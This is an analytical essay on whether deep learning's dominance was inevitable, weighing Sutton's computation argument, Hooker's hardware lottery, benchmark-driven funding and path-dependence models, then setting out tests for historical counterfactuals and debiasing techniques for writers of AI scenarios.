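Writers also tend to give today's leading organisations the main roles in their imagined futures. In both *AI 2027* and Intelligence Rising, the main companies are current leaders or closely resemble them. A game designer who did the same in 1970 would have chosen MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon University, which had ARPA's money and the best access to computers. The game would probably have left out many of the people who kept neural network research going in the 1970s, including Teuvo Kohonen and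 Igor Aleksander in Europe and Kunihiko Fukushima and Shun-ichi Amari in Japan.

The leaders didn't see the change coming either. Papert recalls a meeting in late 1985 to plan a journal issue on AI. He knew that research on neural networks was growing, but says he wouldn't have believed that it would soon dominate public discussion of the field. This memory is more credible than most, because hindsight bias would have pushed him to remember expecting it. The meeting took place 16 years after *Perceptrons* came out, so it is safer for *AI 2027*, which covers about five years, to feature today's leaders than for a scenario that runs to the 2040s.

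## Was deep learning bound to win?

*Deep learning* means training neural networks with many layers. Its breakthrough came in 2012 at ImageNet, a contest in which programs identified objects in photographs. A network called AlexNet had an error rate of 15%, compared with 26% for the runner-up. IEEE Spectrum's *The Turbulent Past and Uncertain Future of Artificial Intelligence* reports that almost every team used neural networks the following year, and the approach has led AI research ever since.

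Whether deep learning's win was inevitable depends on how specifically the win is described. The claim that neural networks would have beaten their rivals eventually is fairly easy to defend, but it is harder to argue that they had to do so around 2012, or that they had to take over nearly the whole field. People who seem to disagree about inevitability are sometimes defending different claims.

### The argument from computation

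The best-known argument for inevitability comes from a two-page essay by a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, reasons roughly as follows:

1. The cost of computation falls exponentially, so researchers who wait a little longer than a typical project will have far more of it.
2. Most researchers plan as if computation were fixed, so they build their own knowledge of a problem into their programs. This helps at first, and they find it satisfying.
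3. Progress then levels off, and the built-in knowledge gets in the way.
4. The breakthrough eventually comes from a rival method that uses the extra computation for search (trying out many possibilities) or for learning.

His examples come from four fields. The program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had spent years encoding human understanding of chess. Search and learning won in Go about 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs based on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, neural networks replaced methods that looked for edges and simple shapes.

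This is good evidence that researchers underrate computation. It is weaker evidence about deep learning, because the winners used quite different methods. Learning played little part in the 1997 chess program. The early winners in speech recognition were hidden Markov models, which calculate the most likely words behind a series of sounds and are not neural networks. Someone could accept all four steps and still think another learning method might have won.

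Sutton also chose his examples after he knew how they had turned out, and in all of them the methods that relied on computation won. A fairer test would also count general methods that used a lot of computation and failed, but he doesn't mention any.

The extra computation came partly from companies choosing to spend much more, after AlexNet had given them a reason to. IEEE Spectrum cites an OpenAI analysis, which found that the computation used to train the largest AI systems doubled every two years until 2012 and every 3.4 months after that. The yearly increase went from about 41% to more than tenfold, a change too large for cheaper chips to explain.

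Independent discovery is separate evidence for inevitability. If several people find the same idea independently, its discovery probably didn't depend on any one of them. Hooker (2020) counts three inventions of backpropagation, so someone else would probably have found it again if the group that made it popular in the 1980s had never existed. But the earlier inventions changed very little, which shows that discovery was not enough for success. Hooker therefore uses the same history to argue for contingency.

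### The argument from hardware

Hooker introduced the term *hardware lottery* for cases in which a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, and not because it is better than the alternatives. Her argument also has four steps:

1. An idea's results depend on how well it suits the chips and software that researchers can get.
2. Manufacturers develop chips for whoever will buy them, and not to give every research idea a fair test.
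3. An idea can therefore win by suiting the chips, while a better idea looks like a failure.
4. As manufacturers specialise their chips for the winning idea, it becomes more expensive to try anything else.

AlexNet fits this account well. Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, point out that AlexNet's design was nearly identical to one that Yann LeCun had published in 1989. The main innovation was training it on graphics chips, which let its designers go from about 10,000 adjustable numbers to 60 million. Manufacturers had developed those chips for video games. Custom parallel chips for neural networks would have been too expensive to build, and other methods couldn't make as much use of the graphics chips or large datasets.

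Sutton and Hooker would interpret that last fact differently. For Sutton, being able to use more computation makes a method better. Hooker would reply that graphics chips provide one kind of computation, in which many simple calculations run at the same time, so a method that needed another kind would have done badly whatever its merits. Her example is capsule networks, a design whose unusual operations run poorly on chips made for ordinary neural networks. To settle the matter, someone would have to build chips that suited the rival methods and test those methods on a similar scale.

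*Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) applies the same worry to language models. Most of these are *transformers*, a type of neural network that Google researchers introduced in 2017. The paper warns that chips optimised for them could lead researchers to neglect other designs, such as text diffusion, in which a model repeatedly revises a whole passage instead of writing it one word at a time. Text diffusion might prove better in the long run, but it lacks efficient hardware.

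Researchers are not entirely dependent on chip makers, however. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends that they write algorithms for new kinds of hardware before they are widely available, which would also give manufacturers a reason to build them. This advice is sensible but works best for researchers who can wait several years for results.

### How benchmarks narrowed the field

Hardware helps explain why neural networks improved so quickly after 2012, but not why researchers were so interested in the kind of improvement these networks offered. Koch and Peterson trace this interest to a change in how the US government funded AI. They interviewed 45 people from universities, companies and government, searched archives, and analysed 90,000 papers from 14 leading conferences between 1993 and 2018.

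For decades ARPA (later DARPA) had given large grants to a few leading researchers with little oversight, and there was no agreed way to tell whose approach was working. In 1985 Allen Sears, a programme manager there, proposed *benchmarking*. Researchers would test their programs on the same task, using data the programs had not seen, and the most accurate would win the grant.

The first contest, in 1987, was for speech recognition. To the surprise of everyone involved, a hidden Markov model narrowly beat a rule-based system, and the following year it won easily. (Sutton places an earlier victory for these models in the 1970s.) Hidden Markov models had existed since the 1960s, but linguists had dismissed them as "dumb engineering", and computers had been too weak to train them well. The result supports Sutton, since the method that could use more data and computation won. But the field accepted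 the method only after a funder had set up a contest that measured what it was good at.

Benchmarks rewarded accuracy but gave no credit for learning from few examples, using little electricity or being easy to explain. Many researchers still valued those qualities in the 1990s and 2000s, and several families of methods, including decision trees, support vector machines and Bayesian models, were popular at different times. In 2013, the number of papers on deep learning rose sharply. The number on other methods stayed roughly flat, so their share shrank because the field was growing fast.

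Koch and Peterson attribute this partly to career incentives, because the safest way to beat a record is to adjust the method that set it. They also point to the growing influence of companies. In 2022 the US government spent more than $6 billion on AI research, while Google, Microsoft and Meta spent at least $20 billion. A senior scientist at Apple told them that adding data and computation guarantees some improvement, but nobody can predict an intellectual breakthrough.

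The publication data show that the field narrowed, but not why. Researchers would also have neglected the other methods if deep learning had been better in every way that mattered. Koch and Peterson's account of the early decades also needs some caution, because they repeat the old story that *Perceptrons* killed neural network research.

Their most persuasive evidence that deep learning was not bound to win is the measure DARPA used to judge programs. If DARPA had rewarded the programs that learned from the fewest examples, a different method might have led the field and attracted the best students. Deep learning might still have won later, once companies wanted accurate products and had the data to train them.

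### An urn and a market

When early success attracts money and talent, a small lead can grow into a large one. Economists call this *path dependence*, meaning the outcome depends on early events, including small or accidental ones. An urn is the simplest way to show this.

Suppose an urn contains one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back, and adds another of the same colour. If the first ball is red, the urn now holds two red balls and one blue, so the second draw has a two-in-three chance of being red. The same holds for blue, so the first two draws match two times in three.

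The chance of drawing two reds is 1/2 × 2/3, or one in three. The chance of two blues is also one in three, which leaves one in three for one of each. However long the game lasts, every possible total for red is equally likely. After ten draws, there are 11 possible totals, from zero to ten. In the long run, red's share approaches a fixed value, which can be anywhere between 0% and 100%.

The early draws matter most. Drawing a red ball first raises red's share from 50% to 67%, while drawing one after 1,000 draws raises it by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Someone who sees the urn only at the end, when it is 90% red, might look for the quality that made red successful, even though neither colour is inherently more likely to be drawn.

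Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, showed that chance can decide which technology wins even when the technologies differ and people choose between them on purpose. His model has two technologies, A and B, and two kinds of buyer, one preferring A and the other B. The buyers arrive one at a time in random order, and each technology improves as more people adopt it.

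Puffert's *Path Dependence* illustrates the model with numbers. At the start, a buyer who prefers A gets a payoff of 10 from A and 8 from B, and a buyer who prefers B gets the reverse. Every ten adopters of a technology raise its payoff by 1 for everyone who comes later. At first, all buyers choose their favourite. But once A is more than 20 adopters ahead, its payoff has gained more than 2 points on B's, so even buyers who prefer B choose A. From then on A's lead can only grow, and the market is *locked in*.

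Until that point, each buyer is equally likely to raise or lower A's lead by one. Both technologies start with a 50% chance of winning. If A gets 10 adopters ahead, its chance rises to about 74%. This market always ends with a single winner, whereas the urn can stay 70% red indefinitely.

A bad outcome can occur without chance. In another version of the model, all buyers have the same preferences, and the payoffs are as follows.

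| Previous adopters of the technology | 0 | 30 | 60 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff from A | 10 | 13 | 16 | 19 |
| Payoff from B | 4 | 13 | 22 | 31 |

The first buyer chooses A, because 10 is more than 4. This makes A slightly better for the second buyer, who chooses it too, and so on. Nobody ever adopts B, although every later buyer would have been better off if the early ones had chosen it.

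AI research has similar feedback. Nvidia noticed that researchers were using its graphics chips for other kinds of computing, so it created CUDA, software that made this easier. Alex Krizhevsky then used CUDA to write AlexNet. Each researcher who works on neural networks also leaves code, trained students and known tricks that help the next one. The model is hard to apply because nobody can fill in B's row. An approach that researchers have barely tried might produce great results after ten years of work, or it might never get past 4.

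### Do better technologies break through?

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis think path dependence rarely leads to serious mistakes, because buyers and sellers can look ahead. If B will eventually be much better, a company that owns it can sell it below cost until enough people have adopted it, then raise the price and make a profit.

Liebowitz and Margolis (1995), in *Path Dependence, Lock-in, and History*, distinguish three forms of path dependence. In the first, the outcome depends on history but nothing better was available, as when a country drives on the left. In the second, the outcome turns out to be worse than an alternative, but nobody could have known in time or afforded to change it. In the third, people stay with a worse option even though they know of a better one and would gain by switching. They consider only the third form a real market failure, and they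 doubt that anyone has found an example. In an encyclopedia entry on FindLaw, they reserve the word "lock-in" for cases in which people know of superior alternatives and the cost of switching is not high.

The best-known dispute is about the QWERTY keyboard. The economist Paul David argued that it won largely because typing schools happened to teach touch-typing on it first, and that it then shut out the superior Dvorak keyboard. Liebowitz and Margolis found that the evidence for Dvorak's superiority came from dubious experiments, and cited studies that put its advantage at no more than 2% to 6%. Puffert notes that they never addressed David's point about the typing schools. So QWERTY may well have won because of historical accident, but the outcome seems to have done little harm.

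Puffert's main reply to Liebowitz and Margolis is that people usually can't foresee which technology will be better, especially when both are new. This applies to AI research even more than to keyboards. Liebowitz and Margolis's remedy also works best when someone owns the better technology, but a company that spends ten years on an unfashionable approach may see rivals copy its published results.

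Still, AI's history offers some support for their optimism. Symbolic AI had most of the money and prestige in the 1970s but lost its lead to statistical methods, and support vector machines were more popular than neural networks in the early 2000s but later lost their lead too. When AlexNet won by 11 percentage points, most other teams switched within a year. Researchers evidently do change course when a rival is clearly better on a measure they care about. AlexNet doesn't show that they would do the same for an approach like B, which looks worse until many people have worked on it.

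### Expert systems and the Fifth Generation project

Expert systems are a useful test because they had money, fame and purpose-built hardware, and still lost. One system, R1, used rules to configure minicomputers for the Digital Equipment Corporation, and another, MYCIN, diagnosed diseases. According to *Implications for AI Research* (Senator, 2026), companies were investing about $1 billion a year by 1985. Several firms sold workstations designed to run Lisp, the programming language most AI researchers used.

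Sutton's argument implies that building in human knowledge will help at first and then stop helping. This is more or less what happened with rule-based systems, which were unreliable outside the situations their rules covered, couldn't learn, and were expensive to maintain. Koch and Peterson describe a medical program that diagnosed a man with a disease of the female reproductive system because nobody had written a rule connecting the disease with the patient's sex.

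IEEE Spectrum attributes the crash of the late 1980s to expert systems' need for specialised machines, which couldn't compete with cheap desktop computers. But Senator describes how companies moved the software to ordinary computers, and this did not restore the boom. The main cost was paying people to collect the rules and write them down, which remained expensive on any machine.

The Cyc project tested hand-written knowledge for an unusually long time. Douglas Lenat began it in 1984 to give a computer common sense, and by 2017 his team had entered 24.5 million rules. IEEE Spectrum judged in 2021 that Cyc was still nowhere near general intelligence. Its budget was tiny compared with what companies now spend on neural networks, so the comparison is not fair. Still, more than 30 years of work should have produced clearer signs of success if rules were the main thing missing.

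Expert systems also failed for reasons that had little to do with either argument. Diagnosis is a small part of a doctor's job, for example, so even a good diagnostic program saved little time. Some of the technology survived because database companies such as Oracle added rule-processing to their products, where people stopped thinking of it as AI.

Japan's Fifth Generation project comes closer to a direct test of Hooker's argument. In the 1980s the Japanese government began a ten-year effort to build supercomputers for future AI. Their designers built them for logic programming, in which a programmer states facts and rules and the computer works out what follows. Logic programming still did not become the standard way to build AI, which suggests that suitable hardware is not enough to make an idea win.

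Hooker's account can fit this result only with a change. Senator reports that the Lisp workstations fell behind because general-purpose machines from companies such as Sun had far more customers. Special hardware seems to need a large market outside AI, which graphics chips had because of video games. The change is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because whenever an idea fails despite having its own hardware, a defender can say the hardware wasn't popular enough.

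In most versions of history, therefore, *some* learning method that could use a lot of computation would probably have succeeded. Neural networks were a strong candidate, since people kept inventing ways to train them and American banks were already using them to read cheques in the 1990s. The date looks much more accidental, because without the games industry researchers might have waited many years for cheap parallel chips. The claim of inevitability is weakest for deep learning's takeover of almost the whole field, which depended on what funders measured and what a few rich companies decided to buy.

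### The successes of 2025 and 2026

Neural networks have since exceeded many of the limits people described. In 2021 IEEE Spectrum wrote that deep-learning systems served narrow purposes and couldn't transfer their abilities between tasks. Companies now sell models that can each write software, solve mathematics problems and translate languages. Epoch AI's July 2026 results on rebuilding real programs are also hard to reconcile with the 2021 description.

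These successes are strong evidence that deep learning has a high ceiling. They also give the inevitability argument some support, because a method this powerful would have worked well for anyone who found it, by whatever route. But they are very weak evidence about the ceilings of other approaches. Corporate investment in AI exceeded $252 billion in 2024, according to Senator. He also counted papers with "large language model" or its abbreviation in the title at a major AI conference, and found one in 2022 and 264 in 2025. If an approach with a handful of researchers does worse than one with thousands, nobody can tell how much of the difference is due to the approach itself.

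Some researchers expect the field to need a new approach. François Chollet, a prominent developer of deep-learning software, told Koch and Peterson that the cost of a training run had risen from $1 million to $100 million while the models had become perhaps twice as good. He thought companies would keep paying for small gains until the approach stopped producing them, and that "at some point we will have to explore new things". Models have improved a great deal since he said this, in early 2024 at the latest, so his estimate of the gains looks too low, as far as "twice as good" has a clear meaning. His longer-term prediction has no date, so recent progress can't refute it.

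Senator is less committed. He accepts that larger models might lead to AGI but thinks language models will more likely become one component among several, as expert systems did. He wrote this soon after GPT-5 came out in 2025, and better models have appeared since. The most relevant evidence for his view may be Epoch AI's board-game test, which found little sign that models learn from experience. Fixing this could require a new method, or larger networks could overcome it as they have other weaknesses.

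"Another approach" can also mean very different things. Text diffusion would replace the transformer but keep neural networks. The systems that IEEE Spectrum calls neuro-symbolic use neural networks to perceive the world and rules to reason about it. Either could succeed without showing that deep learning was a mistake, and both can reuse much of what researchers have already built.

An approach that shared little with neural networks would have a harder time. AlexNet's designers needed only consumer graphics chips and a public collection of photographs. A new method that beat neural networks on a similar budget could still win over the field quickly. But if it needed a $100 million training run to beat them, someone would have to pay for the run before seeing any good evidence that the method worked.

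## How can a claim about what might have happened be tested?

Nobody can rerun the 2000s without video games to find out how long a lack of cheap parallel chips would have delayed deep learning. But any claim about the delay depends on several smaller assumptions, and people can check some of them.

### Why causes imply counterfactuals

A historian who writes that cheap graphics chips caused the rise of deep learning is also claiming that without those chips, deep learning would have risen later or not at all. Levy (2015), in *Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis*, states the general rule that if x is a cause of y, y would probably have been different had x been different. In a drug trial, the patients who take a placebo show what happens without the drug. History has no such control group, so historians have to imagine one, as Tetlock (2015) explains in *Counterfactual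 History*.

Levy makes one exception, for a historian who claims only that x was *enough* to produce y, which leaves open what would have happened without x. For example, cheap graphics chips may have been enough for deep learning to take off, but large clusters of ordinary computers might have been enough too.

Many historians distrust counterfactuals, but Lebow (2000), in *What's So Different About a Counterfactual?*, shows that historians often use them in ordinary historical writing without examining them. His example is E. H. Carr, who dismissed counterfactuals as parlour games but also argued that Stalin hijacked the Bolshevik Revolution, which implies that socialism would have developed differently without Stalin.

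Some counterfactuals rest on good data. Lebow describes how Jay Winter worked out the ages of the British soldiers who died in the First World War. Winter used prewar life-insurance records to estimate what death rates would have been in peacetime, then subtracted these from the actual rates. Claims about the course of a technology can rarely draw on such records, so they need other tests.

### The six criteria

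The best-known tests come from the psychologist Philip Tetlock and the political scientist Aaron Belkin, who edited *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics* (1996). They call the imagined change to the past the *antecedent* and its supposed result the *consequent*. *Connecting principles* are the assumptions that lead from one to the other. A good counterfactual should meet six criteria:

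1. *Clarity*: specify and delimit the antecedent and the consequent.
2. *Logical consistency*, or *cotenability*: specify connecting principles that are compatible with each other and with the antecedent.
3. *Historical consistency*, or the *minimal-rewrite rule*: choose an antecedent that alters as few well-established historical facts as possible.
4. *Theoretical consistency*: use connecting principles that agree with well-established theories about the link between antecedent and consequent.
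5. *Statistical consistency*: use connecting principles that agree with well-established statistical generalisations about that link.
6. *Projectability*: work out what else should be true if the connecting principles are right, and check it against further observations of the real world.

Lebow discusses a distinction between plausible and miracle counterfactuals that helps explain the minimal-rewrite rule. A *plausible* counterfactual changes something that could easily have gone differently. Archduke Franz Ferdinand, for example, survived one attack in Sarajevo in 1914 and died only because his procession took a wrong turn and stopped in front of another assassin. A *miracle* counterfactual, such as a Cold War without nuclear weapons, changes something that could not realistically have been otherwise. Removing nuclear weapons would mean rewriting a century of science and politics.

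Miracle counterfactuals, which rest on implausible changes, still have uses. The political scientist John Mueller imagined a Cold War without nuclear weapons to ask whether memories of the Second World War would have kept the peace anyway. But such counterfactuals can't show that history nearly took another course. Even a plausible change must also have had a real chance of producing the claimed result. Franz Ferdinand could easily have survived, but historians still disagree about whether that would have prevented the First World War.

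### If graphics chips had come ten years later

Consider the claim that neural networks would have stayed marginal for another decade if cheap graphics chips had arrived ten years later.

The claim is too vague to test because "marginal" could refer to research papers, products or prestige. Koch and Peterson found that the number of papers on deep learning rose sharply in 2013. A clearer version of the claim is that this rise would not have come before 2023 if chips as powerful as AlexNet's had gone on sale ten years later at the same price.

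The claim should also say why the chips were late. The philosopher Veli Virmajoki gives an example in *Squeezing Water out of Stones. On Historical Counterfactuals* (2020). He ate oatmeal for breakfast. If there had been none because his children had finished it, he would have eaten bread, but if there had been none because he hadn't gone shopping, there would probably have been no bread either. Similarly, if graphics chips were late because all chips improved slowly, ordinary processors would have been slower too, and neural networks could not have run on them instead. Virmajoki's solution is to choose a cause that does not also affect the outcome in another way. Weak demand for video games is fairly close to such a cause.

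The claim then depends on at least four connecting principles: that no other hardware could have done the job at a similar price, that nobody would have paid much more to do it without graphics chips, that rival methods would not have been overtaken in some other way, and that researchers would not have switched to neural networks without a result as striking as AlexNet's.

These four are compatible with each other, but the opposing argument is harder to keep consistent. Someone might say that without graphics chips, a company would soon have built cheap chips for neural networks. The economic historian Robert Fogel argued similarly that the American economy would have grown only slightly more slowly without railways, partly because cars would have come earlier. Jon Elster, a social theorist, objected that anyone with the technology to build cars could also have built railways. By the same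 reasoning, a manufacturer that could make cheap parallel chips for neural networks could have made them for games. Weak demand for games would explain why it didn't, but then it is unclear who would have bought enough neural network chips to make them cheap.

Virmajoki thinks critics can take this criterion too far, because the antecedent doesn't have to follow from the same theory that leads to the consequent. If a colony of bacteria doubles every hour and now numbers 4,000, we can work out that 8,000 would have become 16,000 an hour later, even though the doubling rule means there could not have been 8,000 now. So a historian can suppose that the chips came later and ask what would have followed, as long as nobody takes this as an explanation of how the delay could have happened.

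The claim fits the minimal-rewrite rule poorly. Levy warns that social and economic structures usually develop gradually, so whatever changed them would have changed much else too. Ten years of weak demand for games would have altered the chip industry, film effects and scientific computing. Assuming such weak demand therefore requires a much larger change to history than assuming that the archduke's driver had not taken a wrong turn in Sarajevo.

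A smaller change to history would be for Alex Krizhevsky, who wrote AlexNet, to have chosen another project. But the chips, the software and the photographs would still have been there, and another group might have done the same thing a year or two later. The historian Paul Schroeder complained of this difficulty, arguing that a major counterfactual changes too much to explain what happened and a minor one changes too little. Levy replies that small events sometimes have large effects, as when a few disputed ballots in Florida decided the American presidential election of 2000. This reply is fair for presidential elections but less convincing for an invention that several groups could have made.

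As for theory, Hooker's hardware argument supports the claim, while Sutton's argument from computation suggests a shorter delay, since ordinary processors were getting cheaper too. Neither theory is well established, and Lebow doubts that any theory in the social sciences is. He recommends that authors name the theories they rely on so that readers can judge.

As a rough calculation, suppose the computation that a dollar buys on ordinary processors doubles every two years. It would then grow 32-fold in ten years, so a lack of graphics chips would account for a ten-year delay only if the chips gave researchers about 32 times as much useful computation per dollar. If the advantage was eightfold, ordinary processors would have caught up in six years. A company willing to spend four times as much as AlexNet's designers could have cut that delay to two years.

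At least one company was willing to spend more. In 2012 researchers at Google trained a neural network with about a billion connections on 16,000 ordinary processor cores. Their work did not convince the field as AlexNet did, but it makes a full decade of neglect harder to believe.

The last criterion, projectability, requires the claim to yield further predictions. If computation was the obstacle, people should have adopted neural networks early for tasks that needed little of it. The banks' cheque readers of the 1990s fit this prediction. Training AlexNet on ordinary processors from 2012 should also be very slow or very expensive. Anyone with the old hardware could measure this and replace the guessed 32 with a measured figure.

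| Link in the argument | Support |
|---|---|
| Graphics chips made AlexNet possible on a small budget | Good: its design was nearly the same as one from 1989, but the chips allowed a far larger network |
| No other hardware offered similar value | Partly measurable: it depends on how much faster graphics chips were |
| Nobody would have paid much more | Doubtful: Google was already training large networks on ordinary processors |
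| Rival methods would have kept their lead until 2023 | A guess: nobody knows how they would have developed |
| Researchers needed a striking result before they would switch | Some: most ImageNet teams switched within a year of AlexNet's win |

The evidence supports a delay of some years, but the estimate of a full decade depends mostly on guesses about what rich companies and rival researchers would have done.

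### Convenient stories and long chains

Carr complained that counterfactuals are self-serving, because historians choose the turning points that suit their views. Tetlock has evidence that experts do something similar. He asked them whether the Soviet Union would still have existed in the 1990s if Ronald Reagan had not been president in the 1980s. Conservatives tended to say it probably would, and liberals tended to say it probably wouldn't. The answers matched the experts' politics so closely that the question could have been used in a test of ideology.

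Tetlock notes that liberals and conservatives both accept that Reagan nearly died in the 1981 shooting, but they disagree about what would have followed if he had died. The same is probably true in AI. Hardly anyone disputes that AlexNet ran on graphics chips, but someone who sells chips, or who has spent a career on a rival method, has a reason to prefer one account of what would have happened without those chips. Imagining an alternative in detail can also make it seem more likely.

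Levy proposes testing each counterfactual against a rival one. For example, many people assumed that Al Gore would not have invaded Iraq if he had won the 2000 election. Frank Harvey examined Gore's beliefs, his likely advisers, public opinion and the failures of American intelligence, and concluded that Gore would probably have gone to war too. Other scholars contest this, but the comparison produced new evidence, because few people before Harvey had thought that Gore's advisers were relevant to explaining George W. Bush's decision to invade.

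For graphics chips, the rival claim might be that neural networks would have taken off by about 2016 on clusters of ordinary processors. Both sides could then look for the same facts, such as the cost of training on clusters and the budgets companies had approved before AlexNet.

Some historians would also limit which turning points an author may choose. Niall Ferguson would accept only alternatives that people considered at the time and wrote down. This would rule out much invention, but Levy thinks it is too strict, because people don't write everything down and some records are lost. He adds that it matters why an option was neglected. If a funder never read a proposal because it got lost in the post, imagining that it was funded requires only a small change to history. If the funder rejected it as too expensive, a historian would also have to change the budget or the funder's judgement.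 By this standard, more money for neural networks in the 1960s is a larger change than it first appears, because at least one of the officials who had backed them thought the hardware wasn't ready.

Like scenarios, counterfactuals become less likely with every added step. Lebow invented an extreme example in which Mozart prevents both world wars by living to 65. Mozart has to develop a new style, other artists have to adopt it, Romanticism has to weaken, and the change in the arts has to restrain nationalism. If there are five steps at 50% each, the chance that all of them happen is about 3%. The claim about graphics chips has fewer steps, but if each of its four connecting principles had an independent 70% chance of being right, the chance that all four were right would be only 24%.

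The political scientist James Fearon would therefore consider only counterfactuals whose effects are close in time and place to their causes. Lebow thinks this would rule out many of the most interesting ones. He also points out that the arithmetic doesn't make the actual course of history inevitable, because although any one alternative world is very unlikely, there are a great many of them. An author should therefore say whether a claim is about one particular world, a group of similar worlds, or any world other than the real one. For example, "deep learning would not have taken over in 2013" is much easier to defend than "support vector machines would still lead the field in 2023".

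A long chain of events can also return history to its earlier course. Levy calls an event that does this a *redirecting counterfactual*. Some historians say that an attack on an American base at Pleiku in 1965 caused the United States to escalate the war in Vietnam. McGeorge Bundy, a presidential adviser at the time, compared such attacks to streetcars, because another would come along if one was missed. Neural networks might likewise have advanced by another route, through a cluster of ordinary processors, a chip designed for mobile phones or a more efficient way to train.

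An outcome can therefore be easier to predict than its date. Levy makes a similar point about the stock market, whose overall value is easier to predict over a long period than a short one. But the argument holds only if there is a reason to expect different paths to lead back to the same outcome. Cheaper computation is a weak reason to expect the same companies to lead or the same kinds of product to appear.

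### Mapping several pasts

Tetlock and Belkin found it disturbing that each school of thought could produce its own favourite counterfactuals. Virmajoki is not disturbed by this, and proposes that scholars map the possible histories each theory allows instead of looking for the single most likely one. They would choose an antecedent, derive principles from each of several theoretical frameworks, and work out which histories follow.

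Suppose again that graphics chips arrive late. If suitable hardware decides which ideas win, neural networks stay marginal until the chips arrive, and researchers may commit to something else in the meantime. If cheap computation of any kind decides it, neural networks are a few years late. If the choice of benchmark matters most, the result depends on whether funders keep rewarding accuracy. All three explanations allow some delay, but they differ on how long it lasts and whether it is permanent, and a researcher can use the map to see which difference to investigate.

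Virmajoki applies the same method to the future of science. In his example, he assumes structural realism, the view that successful theories get the structure of the world right even when they are wrong about what it contains. He then asks whether a new particle accelerator could still lead to a fundamental change in physics. A similar question about AI in 2026 is whether researchers would switch to text diffusion if a new kind of chip made it much cheaper than transformers. The theory that hardware determines which ideas succeed suggests that many would. A theory that stresses accumulated code and skills suggests that most would stay with transformers unless the gain was very large.

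Virmajoki has a practical reason for keeping several theories under consideration. Testing them by their predictions takes a long time, and people have to prepare for the future before the results are in. New schools of thought will also keep appearing. But his approach makes it easy for a poor theory to survive, since it can always be kept as one of the alternatives. He thinks scholars can judge the credibility of theories to some extent, though he doesn't set out a procedure for it. Some theories about AI can also be tested without waiting decades. For example, if a new chip goes on sale next year, anyone can count how many researchers adopt it.

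### Teaching a lost approach

Researchers can occasionally try out part of an abandoned approach. Gregor Mendel treated the colour of a pea as either yellow or green. In the early 1900s the English zoologist W. F. R. Weldon objected that peas come in many intermediate shades, and that the effect of an inherited factor depends on the rest of an organism's inheritance and on its surroundings. He died in 1906 before finishing his book on the subject, and genetics courses commonly begin with Mendel's peas.

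In *Genetic Determinism in the Genetics Curriculum* (2017), Annie Jamieson and Gregory Radick describe a university course that began from Weldon's ideas instead. It taught modern genetics but emphasized how development and environment make organisms vary. They compared its students with students on a standard introductory course, asking both groups before and after the courses how far they thought genes determine what people are like. On average, students on the Weldonian course became less determinist, while those on the standard course did not change.

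The study was exploratory and didn't assign students to the courses at random, so the groups may have differed in ways that affected their responses. A change in attitude at the end of a course also may not last. The experiment tests only one part of a much longer counterfactual. It suggests that a course can introduce genetics without starting from Mendel, and that the starting point influences what students believe, but it can't show that biologists would have made the same discoveries, or made them as quickly, if Weldon had lived to finish his book.

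A close equivalent in AI would be a first course that starts with logic programming or probabilistic models and introduces neural networks late. Researchers could give its graduates and those of a standard course the same unfamiliar problems and record which methods they tried. If the groups chose differently, this would be evidence that training helps keep the dominant approach dominant.

A more direct test would rerun the ImageNet contest of 2012. Teams would get the same photographs, a generous budget and modern chips, but could not use neural networks. If the older methods got close to AlexNet's error rate of 15%, that would be evidence against the usual account that they had reached their limit. The organisers could also run contests that reward something other than accuracy, to see whether a different method would win.

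The teams would have an unfair advantage from knowing much of what researchers have learned since 2012, but also an unfair disadvantage because their methods have been developed far less since then. A failure would therefore be hard to interpret unless the teams had several years and enough money to build their own tools. A success would be more informative, particularly if it used ideas already published in 2012.

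## Which methods keep alternatives open when scenarios are written?

People who write AI scenarios have to keep considering other paths while the leading approach gets most of the news coverage. They usually have only weeks, so they can't rerun the ImageNet contest without neural networks, which would take years. Several quicker procedures might help. In the best-tested one, which takes only minutes, the writer explains how one outcome could come about and then how a different one could.

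### Explaining a different outcome

This procedure is meant to counter hindsight bias and the related tendency to find an event more likely after explaining how it might happen.

In 1977, Paul Slovic and Baruch Fischhoff tested whether people show less hindsight bias when they explain how the opposite result could have occurred. Their participants read how researchers had designed some experiments. Those who also learned the results found them less surprising, and thought a repeat more likely to give the same result, than people who considered the results only as possibilities. Explaining the opposite result reduced this bias but did not eliminate it, according to *Considering Alternative Outcomes of Research* (Munnich, Adolfo and colleagues, 2023). FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises* lists a successful replication from 2021 with 608 participants, but it repeated the experiment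 that showed the bias and did not test whether explaining the opposite result reduces it.

*Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) reports two experiments, with 150 participants in total, in which prompting people to consider the opposite corrected their judgement more than asking them to be as fair and unbiased as possible. One experiment tested how people take in new evidence about social issues, and the other tested how they check their impressions of someone's personality. An editor who wants balanced AI scenarios should probably require a paragraph on a rival outcome rather than make a general plea for balance.

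Explaining a second outcome can offset the effect of explaining the first, even when the two aren't opposites. Hirt and Markman (1995), in *Multiple Explanation*, gave 307 students the records of a successful and an unsuccessful firefighter. Each had made two risky choices and two cautious ones, so the records showed no link between risk-taking and success. Students who explained why risk-takers might do better then estimated a correlation of 0.65, while those who explained why risk-takers might do worse estimated −0.17. Students who explained two different relationships gave average estimates between 0.26 and 0.33, whichever two they had explained, close to the 0.32 given by students who had explained nothing.

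So the second explanation cancelled the effect of the first, but students still held the belief they would have held anyway, which the records didn't support. A writer who already assumes that every advance in AI will come from larger language models may well keep assuming it after explaining two futures, particularly if both contain larger language models.

In another experiment, 548 students read about an upcoming match between two fictional football teams. Explaining a narrow win and then a crushing win for the *same* team removed the bias about as well as explaining a win for each side. Almost any second story seemed to work, as long as people found it believable. Hirt and Markman tested whether believability mattered with 115 baseball fans in 1993, when seven teams were competing in one division of the National League.

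| What the fans explained | Average chance they gave the Montreal Expos |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 46% |
| The Expos finish first | 69% |
| The Expos, then the St. Louis Cardinals | 45% |
| The Expos, then the Chicago Cubs | 51% |
| The Expos, then a team of the fan's choice | 45% |
| The Expos, then the Florida Marlins | 64% |

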